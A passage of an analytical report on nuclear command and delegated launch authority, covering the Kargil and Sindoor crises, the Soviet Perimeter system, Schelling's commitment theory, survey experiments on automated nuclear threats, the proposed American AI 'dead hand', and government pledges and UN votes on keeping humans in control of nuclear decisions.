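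### Reading an opponent whose decision-maker is unknown

Vajpayee had the same difficulty after his telephone call on 24 May. If Sharif was lying, pressure on him could work, because he could order the troops home. If the army had misled Sharif, Vajpayee would have done better to give him evidence and time to use it. If Sharif knew the truth but could not control his generals, threats might only have weakened the one Pakistani leader who wanted to negotiate.

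Official statements were hard to interpret for the same reason. On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon to defend itself, a remark that writers on nuclear threats still argue over. Indian ministers had to guess whether he was speaking for Sharif, the army or neither.

In late May, Indian intelligence recorded two telephone calls between Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, and a senior general in Rawalpindi. The recordings, which India released on 11 June, showed that the army was running the operation but did not establish what Sharif had originally approved.

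Concealment can also make a country's restraint hard to recognise. Pakistan kept its air force out of the fighting, and Indian leaders could have read this as a sign that Sharif wanted to limit the conflict. But sending fighters to protect its soldiers would have contradicted Pakistan's claim that they were not there. Lambeth thinks Pakistan held back mainly because it was outnumbered, as India had about 750 front-line fighters to Pakistan's 350.

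Pakistani leaders knew much better who decided in Delhi, because Vajpayee had stated the limit himself and Mishra had qualified it on television. But they could not have known about Tipnis's exception. If an Indian pilot had chased an F-16 across the Line, Sharif and Musharraf would reasonably have concluded that Vajpayee had broken his word. The Indian Express reported in 2017 that on 24 June an Indian aircraft had come close to bombing a post where both men were visiting troops, which would have been more dangerous. The pilot would not have known who was there, but the Pakistani army would have had trouble believing that.

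### Operation Sindoor, May 2025

India next used air power on a large scale against Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. A week later, Indian officials told reporters that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had given the armed forces complete freedom to choose the method, targets and timing of the response. In an interview with The Morung Express that summer, Malik contrasted Vajpayee's restraint with what he called Modi's proactive doctrine.

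Operation Sindoor began early on 7 May with attacks on nine sites that India linked to militant groups, some of them deep inside Pakistan. Aircraft and missiles could now strike targets that Vajpayee had put out of bounds. Indian and Pakistani pilots still stayed on their own sides, according to Ganguly and Warren. India lost at least three aircraft, and they think probably four or more. General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, admitted that India lost aircraft on the first night but did not say how many.

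On 10 June Captain Shiv Kumar, the Indian defence attaché in Indonesia, told a seminar in Jakarta that India had lost aircraft because political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences. He said that after the losses the forces changed tactics and attacked military installations. When the Indian press reported his remarks at the end of the month, the embassy said that he had been quoted out of context. It said he had meant that India's armed forces serve under civilian leaders, unlike some in the neighbourhood, and that the operation targeted terrorist infrastructure and was not meant to escalate. In August the air chief, A. P. Singh, said that the government had imposed no restrictions and that any limits were the forces' own.

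The embassy did not deny the limit Kumar had described. A government that says it wants to hit only militants and avoid escalation has in effect told its air force not to begin with Pakistani radars, even if officers then choose every target. Singh's statement is harder to reconcile with Kumar's, unless the commanders inferred the limit from the aim they had been given. In 1999, Vajpayee let the forces bomb Pakistani soldiers, but only on the Indian side of the Line. If Kumar was right, Modi let them strike far inside Pakistan but at first kept them from attacking its military.

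The limit did not last. On the night of 9 May, after Pakistani strikes on Indian military targets, India hit at least six Pakistani air bases. The fighting stopped the next day. Ganguly and Warren expect India to attack air defences and other military targets from the start next time. That would protect Indian pilots but could also damage the radars Pakistan relies on for warning of a nuclear attack.

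## The Soviet Perimeter retaliation system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to order nuclear retaliation if an attack killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Eisenhower had prepared for the same danger by giving a few generals advance permission to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Soviet leaders would instead switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If nuclear weapons then exploded on Soviet territory and communications with Moscow failed, a small crew in a bunker could send the launch order. The name Dead Hand, often used for the whole system, better fits a fully automatic version that Soviet engineers designed and, on most of the evidence, their superiors rejected.

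The firmest evidence on Perimeter is one observed missile test and one Soviet document. The rest comes mainly from people who worked on the system. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, wrote a book on nuclear command and talked to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The journalist David Hoffman summarised his own research in an interview on Daily Kos (2009). The most careful recent reconstruction is in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), which draws on Yarynich's book and Soviet papers.

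### From the crisis order to the launch

| Step | Person or machine | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders enable the system in a crisis | People | Yarynich's book and interviews |
| Sensors detect nuclear explosions | Machine | Interviews |
| Equipment registers that contact with the high command has ended | Machine, possibly with a check by the crew | Interviews |
| The bunker sends the launch order | People, on most accounts | Interviews, which conflict |
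| Command rockets take off and broadcast the order | Machine | Interviews and the 1984 test |
| Nuclear missiles launch | Machine, without needing local crews | Interviews and the 1984 test |

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command. The party's general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably all have taken part in the decision over a secure network and sent the command from briefcase terminals. The command opened the channels that would carry a launch order and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order if certain conditions were met. Because the preliminary command did not itself order a launch, the leaders could give it in response to an alarm that might prove false.

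At this stage, Blair writes, the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message, containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. He also wrote that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack without their presidents. Podvig says the preliminary command required the national leaders' authorisation. If both are right, Soviet political control at this step depended on officers obeying a rule, as American control had before coded locks.

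Once the launch order left the bunker, a buried antenna would transmit it to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which carried radio equipment instead of warheads. These rockets would launch automatically and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, pass over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire. Ordinary missiles could then launch from their silos, or even from trucks, without any action by the crews beside them. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the command rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary silos could. He was one of many Soviet officials interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon.

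On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union tested the last two steps. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart but saw nothing remarkable. Blair's sources later explained that the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

### What the crew in the bunker had to do

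The accounts differ most over the crew. In Blair's version, the crew only carries out "certain mechanical procedures", while the equipment itself composes the launch order and transmits it. Hoffman describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground, in a small town outside Moscow, with a checklist of three conditions:

- The leadership has switched the system on.
- All communication with the Kremlin and the commanders has stopped.
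- Seismic and other evidence shows that nuclear weapons are hitting the country.

If all three conditions held, the officers were "empowered to launch". According to Thompson's article, quoted in a student's blog post, *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), the authority likewise went to whoever was on duty in the bunker at that moment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took this to mean a single man with a launch button. If three or four officers were on duty instead, they could at least argue about whether to launch.

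Blair's "mechanical procedures" may refer to the same act that Hoffman describes as a decision. The two accounts would then differ in how much judgement the officers were supposed to use. Podvig says this is unknown, but he thinks someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation before any order went out.

Podvig had criticised Blair's account earlier, in the comments under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). He argued that Blair had confused launching missiles without their local crews with deciding automatically to retaliate, two things that have little to do with each other. Much of Perimeter's reputation as a doomsday machine comes from this confusion, but the distinction does not refute Blair's claim that equipment in the bunker composed the order.

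### The fully automatic version

Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the Soviet missile industry's main research institute, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed a trigger to replace the crew. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Hines and colleagues record that the institute's director and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry, approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, evidently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

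According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on Korobushin's advice. But Korobushin had told the same interviewers in December 1992 that the automatic system was in place, that it would fire every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone, and that nobody needed to push a button. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored such systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other witnesses said the trigger was deployed, for use only in a crisis.

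The most useful document is an internal Central Committee paper from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the party department that oversaw the arms industry. He complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. Belyakov wanted the system, so he had no reason to pretend that it did not exist, and he was writing for colleagues who could have corrected him. His complaint is therefore better evidence than Korobushin's recollection, which survives only in an interviewer's notes. Soviet leaders could have changed their minds after 1985, but Podvig concludes from Soviet papers that the idea never won enough support among them and that the system never operated in this mode.

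Like Danilevich, Hoffman says the reason was that even Soviet planners thought it too risky to leave people out of the decision. If Surikov's memory is right, a senior party official was willing to do without the crew, but a marshal insisted on keeping it.

### A reason to wait

Korobushin's figures show why a leader might want such a system. Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but the command treated an attack as confirmed only after its radars had plotted the missiles' course, which left about 14 minutes. A leader who believed he would soon be dead and his missiles useless had those 14 minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war based on radar data. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait for the first explosion, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival.

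Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, said Perimeter was meant to relieve the pressure to attack quickly. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". Blair agreed, telling ABC News for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that relieving the pressure made the Russians less likely to attack on a false warning.

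On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported several missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation of the launch, decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. If he had reported an attack, a general secretary who was sure of retaliation could have waited half an hour and learned that no missiles were coming.

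How much restraint Perimeter added is harder to judge. Podvig describes it as one of several backup channels for a strategy that already called for waiting. A high-level commission had recommended in about 1970 that the Soviet Union absorb an attack before replying, and the normal procedure was to hold the launch order until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack. Korobushin, however, recalled that the missile forces had wanted a control system that could launch as soon as the enemy did, and said that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. An anxious leader thus had both the means to fire quickly and a reason to wait, and nobody knows which would have influenced him more.

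### False conditions, broken links and obedient officers

When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that it was not switched on. That is reassuring about peacetime but not about a crisis, when the system would be on and everyone would be expecting an attack. The combination of sensors is better protection, since an earthquake produces no flash or radiation.

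A small nuclear attack, or an accident, would have been more dangerous than an earthquake. According to one of Podvig's interviews, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for a mistake. If that explosion destroyed the command centre in Moscow, it would have killed the people able to make this choice. Hoffman's three conditions, none of which concerns the size of the attack or who launched it, would then all have been met.

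The second condition is also ambiguous. Silence from Moscow could mean that the leaders were dead, or that they were alive and trying to prevent a launch but a cut cable kept them from communicating, and the officers could not ask which. The captain of the submarine B-59 had faced a similar problem off Cuba in 1962, when he lost contact with Moscow.

The outcome would then depend on how the officers behaved. Thompson imagines a soldier alone underground, surrounded by evidence that his country has just been destroyed. The soldier has a checklist in front of him and has been trained for years to follow checklists. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, and Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

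His answer points to a conflict in the design. If the crew would always obey the checklist, they add little protection against a false alarm. If they might refuse, retaliation is not guaranteed, and a leader has less reason to wait before launching. Petrov's good judgement in 1983 offers limited reassurance, because he could look for confirmation and then pass the question to superiors who were still alive. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

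### A deterrent that nobody announced

A threat of certain retaliation can deter only an enemy who has heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine without announcing it, and the title character points out that a secret one is useless. Perimeter became widely known only in 1993, through Blair's article.

Belyakov's 1985 paper proposed activating the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary", which Podvig presumes would have discouraged an attempt to kill the leadership. The Soviet leaders did not adopt this version, which was meant to frighten Washington, and they told nobody about the system they kept.

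Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), gives three reasons for the secrecy. The Soviets were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. The third reason fits because a system meant to calm Soviet leaders works just as well if only they know about it, but habit would also explain the secrecy. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain any of its nuclear command procedures to the United States, including those that would have been reassuring. It might not have been believed, since its 1982 no-first-use pledge met considerable scepticism. The secrecy is good evidence that Perimeter was not primarily a threat, but the claim that Soviet leaders wanted protection from their own haste still depends on the word of a few insiders.

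Perimeter's secrecy was itself dangerous, because American planners who considered destroying the Soviet command to prevent retaliation could not have known that its destruction was one of the conditions for retaliation.

### Perimeter since the Cold War

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise the system and keep it on alert, and in 2009 he saw no reason to think anyone had shut it down. Yarynich told Thompson that the system was continuously upgraded, and he was no longer sure whether the crew would use a button, a key or some other switch. In December 2011, Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, made the clearest official statement, telling a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He left unclear whether a crew must still send the order, how much discretion it has, and whether the military could activate the system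 without the president.

Russia's published nuclear policy has moved away from waiting for an attack to land before retaliating. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as allowing a launch on warning alone. He suspects the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that actual procedures have changed little, because Russia still has the geography and the survivable missiles that made waiting sensible.

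On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told Trump to remember how dangerous the fabled "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is also known, could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions" in case the statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

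Medvedev had no authority to order a nuclear launch, and the popular name he used refers to a machine that probably never entered service. His post was a taunt and gave no sign that anyone had activated Perimeter, whereas the notification Belyakov wanted in 1985 would have told Washington that the system had been activated.

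## Giving up control to make a threat believable

Leaders from Eisenhower to the Soviet Politburo gave up some control over nuclear weapons so that their forces could still respond if the leaders were dead. A leader might also give up control to win a dispute. An opponent may doubt a threat to start a nuclear war because the leader who made it can change his mind and has strong reasons to. If he can no longer change his mind, the threat becomes easier to believe.

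### Chicken, commitment and chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, developed this reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). It is easiest to see in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather swerve than crash, and knows the other would too. But if one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can't swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. This is called commitment, or tying one's hands. It works only if the other driver sees him do it and still has time to turn.

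Schelling's other idea was the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two mountaineers are roped together, one can't credibly threaten to jump, since he would die too, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip. His partner may then give in to end the danger they share. Schelling thought nuclear crises were likewise "tests of nerve" more than tests of strength.

An automatic launch device could make a threat believable in two ways. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses a version that Schelling called the "little black box". If the box fires only when the opponent crosses an announced line, the opponent has little reason to test whether the threat is real. If the box might start a war on any day until the opponent complies, both sides share the risk of war until then.

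Leaders can limit their own choices in other ways. They can put missiles on high alert, let junior commanders decide whether to escalate, or make threats in public so that backing down would embarrass them at home. In each case, a person still has to give the final order.

### A worked example

Suppose a target gains g by defying a threat, loses L if the threatener carries it out, and thinks the chance of that is p. The target should yield when p × L is greater than g. For example, if g is 10 and L is 1,000, it should yield once p exceeds 1 per cent.

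| Who controls the launch | p | p × L | g | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who would probably back down | 0.5% | 5 | 10 | Defy |
| A machine that would probably fire | 20% | 200 | 10 | Yield |

The machine wins the dispute by raising p, but it may also fire by mistake after the target has yielded. Call the chance of this q. Suppose the threatener also values the prize at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that he would never launch if the choice were his. Without the machine, his threat fails and he neither gains nor loses. With it, he is worse off on average when

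q × 1,000 > (1 − q) × 10,

which happens once q exceeds about 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent he comes out about 5 ahead, and at 2 per cent about 10 behind.

Even a machine that never made a mistake could ruin him, because the target might think he was bluffing or misjudge where the line was. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the target defies him for either reason, and the machine then fires as threatened, he is again about 10 behind.

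A high risk of accident gives the target a reason to yield only if the threatener will switch the machine off once he has what he wants. Otherwise the machine could still misfire after the target yields. Suppose the machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of misfiring each day. A target that expected to hold out for 30 days would face a risk of about 3 per cent, and should yield at once. The threatener runs the same risk, however, and after about ten days that risk outweighs the value of the prize.

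### The Estonia experiments

No government is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz used survey experiments rather than historical cases in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They asked members of the British public and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power and the war in Ukraine having ended in 2025. Britain would be obliged to help defend Estonia, a fellow NATO member.

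In both main versions of the story, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries. He would do this "at the first sign" that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The versions differed in who controlled the launch:

- In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order to his military.
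- In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. "Ultimately, a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision." British and American intelligence confirmed the order and that the system was switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the sentences about the final decision made the contrast too stark, since a real system might include an override. They removed those sentences from the second public study and the study of MPs.

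| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Main versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Did automation make the threat more credible? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it reduce support for defying Putin? | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
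| Did it raise the expected risk of an accident? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Credibility here (p in the worked example) means the respondent's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. An accident means Russia launches by mistake when NATO has not crossed the line.

In the first public study, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using missiles or aircraft. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their support for military spending or for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to harden British opinion on all three, and they suggest that any explicit nuclear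 threat, automated or not, had already done so.

*Out of the Loop*, an earlier working paper by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), compares both versions with a vaguer one, in which Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first public sample, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. MPs put the likelihood of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent on average after the vague warning and between 38 and 40 per cent after either explicit threat. Mentioning nuclear weapons therefore raised MPs' estimates, but having a computer launch them made little further difference.

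### What moved the MPs

The MPs' answers do not fit the simple rule. They thought Russia was about equally likely to strike in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for giving in to such an unprecedented threat. James Johnson similarly argues that when the danger comes from a mechanism outside the leaders' control, the crisis is less a test of will, so backing down does less damage to their reputations.

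The result could also be partly due to chance. Nine percentage points is about ten MPs out of 117, and the average difference on the full seven-point scale of support was only 0.18 points. The second public study used the same wording on a sample nine times as large and found no significant effect on willingness to defy Putin. However, each MP answered about both versions, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

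Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarised the research for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published that August. They report a gain in credibility among the public of "over 13" points, but don't explain why this differs from the 12.3 in the journal. They describe a sample of more than 1,000, so the higher figure may come from the second study. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and say that automation is far from a cure-all for a country trying to coerce others.

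A modest effect may not be worth much to Putin. In the worked example, the threatener loses on average if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the target will defy a machine that will fire. In the first study, more than four in ten people who read about such a machine were still willing to defy it. A prime minister who wanted to intervene would have considerable support from Parliament and the public, although neither would make the decision.

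The experiments also tested only how the target of a threat responds. No participant had to decide whether to switch on such a machine and expose their own country to its mistakes. Because the MPs saw little extra risk of accidents, Schwartz and Horowitz infer that leaders may be slightly less reluctant to automate than some people believe. That is a large inference to draw from a question about another country's machine. They still think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, and that political leaders are often unwilling to give up personal control of crucial decisions.

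### Bluffs and hidden overrides

Respondents also knew that the system was switched on, because two intelligence services had told them so. A real government would have much less evidence. Russia would be unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation helps to win disputes, a leader also has a reason to claim to have an automated system that he has not built.

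A leader could also build a machine that carries out the threat automatically, but secretly keep an override. This is like a driver in a game of chicken throwing a spare steering wheel out of the window. It may fool the other driver, and if it doesn't, the first driver can still swerve. But an opponent should expect a prudent leader to want an override. The danger is that the opponent may then defy a machine that doesn't have one.

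Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim can work even if the target doubts it, and the worked example supports them. If the target sees a one-in-ten chance that the machine is real, it still estimates p at about 2.5 per cent, which is enough to make it yield. The stakes also affect how believable the claim is. A government that is losing a war might plausibly take the risk, as might a dictator who does not trust his own officers. But a leader caught bluffing will find it harder to persuade others next time.

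Other scholars doubt that leaders can leave nuclear war to chance as completely as Schelling's theory suggests. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that, without a doomsday machine, "leaders still must make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons". Even a leader who is frightened or angry in a crisis makes that choice himself.

Schwartz and Horowitz treat the automated system as the exception that Pauly and McDermott allow for, but accept that it does not remove human choice completely. People still have to design the system, switch it on and, if it has an override, decide not to use it. But leaders make their choice earlier, before they know what the opponent will do, why, or whether the sensors are right. Kennedy, by contrast, could hold back the reprisal for the U-2 shot down over Cuba because the decision was still his after the missile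 had been fired.

Automation should also help aggressive threats the most, because leaders would otherwise have the most difficulty making them believable. James Johnson cites research by McDermott and colleagues on revenge, which helps explain why leaders readily commit themselves to retaliation that would gain them nothing. An attacker therefore has good reason to expect a human leader to retaliate. There is much less reason to believe that the same leader would start a nuclear war to keep part of Estonia.

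### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for automation concerns retaliation. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They were mainly worried about shrinking warning times. In the article, which Air University reprinted as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they explain that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might take six.

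They considered three other ways out:

- build forces that could survive a surprise attack and answer it later, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways
- strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming
- place American missiles close enough to put the enemy under the same time pressure, in the hope that both sides will agree to limits

Each had drawbacks, so they added the AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the responses he had approved and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this went further than the Soviet Perimeter system, because the machine would choose the response from its own assessment of the attack. They also wrote that AI was "no panacea", that it had failed many times, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through practice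 the way a computer learns Go.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* described the system in more detail. A newly elected president would work with his advisers to choose a response to each of a range of attack scenarios. During an attack, the system in manual mode would only remind him of his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would itself match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. Several differently designed algorithms would assess the data, and a person would step in if their results differed. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so. Telling the enemy is the commitment Schelling described, and the Soviet leadership never took that step with Perimeter.

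The manual mode has an advantage, because American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, and one who faced an attack would be making the decision for the first time, with minutes to do it. The claim that the design avoids giving AI decision-making authority is less convincing. In automatic mode, somebody or something has to judge which scenario an unforeseen attack most resembles. That judgement could determine whether the response is one missile or hundreds.

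In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) later wrote that the first article had attracted "mostly critical interest" and that its title was meant to draw readers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener (2019) objected in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* that the proposal was too vague to assess, but they did not oppose AI in nuclear command. Of 99 component systems they could identify from public sources, they thought about 39 per cent might plausibly use deep learning, mostly for tasks such as signal processing and communications. None of these uses required a machine that could order a launch. They also asked how errors would build up if many such components fed information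 to one another.

Requiring several algorithms to agree offers some protection against error, but less if they share the same data. In the 1980s a Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and that its bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. Sabotage is another danger. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command chose to do so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack.

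The strongest alternative to an automatic response may be to rely on forces that can survive a first strike, which is the first option on Lowther and McGiffin's own list. They object that this means accepting many American deaths in that strike. But an automatic response would not stop missiles already in flight either, although it might destroy some that the enemy had not yet launched. Both policies save lives mainly by deterring an attack. Survivable forces can do this without risking a launch on a false alarm, because the president can wait for the facts. Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend survivable forces, arguing that a country confident it can retaliate has less reason to automate.

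Lowther and McGiffin fairly reply that submarines and mobile missiles are of little use if nobody survives to give the order. A president can prepare for that by naming successors and protecting communications, or by delegating authority to commanders, as Eisenhower did. The automatic mode would instead require the president to choose responses to attacks that had not happened and then let a machine apply them. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a president may seem unlikely to agree to choose in advance, but say nobody can know because no president has had the option.

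## Government rules on AI in decisions to use force

The American, British and French governments promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's leader accepted a similar principle in 2024. On any ordinary reading, these promises rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. None is a treaty, and none gives other governments a way to verify compliance. The American rules for conventional weapons are looser and mostly concern the judgement of commanders and operators.

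### The nuclear promises

The three Western governments made their promise in a working paper for the United Nations. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the main sentence, which commits them to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise is broad because attack warnings and advice also inform decisions. But the working paper does not mention AI, and each government can decide for itself which actions are critical.

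Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, adds that the State Department put a similar sentence into a draft declaration on military AI and then removed it. The published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. The statement covers less than the 2022 paper, since it would allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person then decided. India took the same narrow position in October 2026, when its delegate told a United Nations committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*.

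Congress has written a version of the principle into law. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires a positive human act. A president could withdraw the 2022 promise alone but cannot withdraw this statement without Congress, although it carries no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have gone further by denying money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

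| Commitment | Legal force | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | None | Actions "critical" to informing or executing a nuclear decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | None | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| American defence act, December 2024 | A statement of policy in law | The execution of a president's decision, among other safeguards |
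| India's statement, October 2026 | None | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Russia joined neither the 2022 paper nor the Biden–Xi statement. Perimeter might not break the Biden–Xi principle if a crew still sends the launch order, but other governments could hardly verify that. The Western promises are just as hard to check.

### Votes at the United Nations

In late 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution.

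| Subject and year | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | India, Russia |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, 2025 (Assembly) | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (Assembly) | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

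Assembly resolutions on these subjects are not binding, but it is still odd that Britain, France and the United States opposed a demand so close to their own promise. The wording suggests two possible reasons. The resolution covers whole systems, while the 2022 paper covers only critical actions, so the resolution could restrict governments that want AI in the less sensitive parts of those systems. It also applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear-armed states tend to resist language that ties their arsenals to disarmament.

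Russia's delegate explained its 2023 vote by saying that the resolution on autonomous weapons would undermine the work of an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The objection is to where governments negotiate, but it also suits a country that wants few limits, because the expert group works by consensus and any member can block a decision. A year later, only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader text on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted against that text's successor in 2025.

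American and Russian negotiators have since taken similar positions on autonomous weapons. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on documents and three sources, that they had removed several safeguards from a draft agreement. The talks ended in November 2026 with a decision to hold more. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

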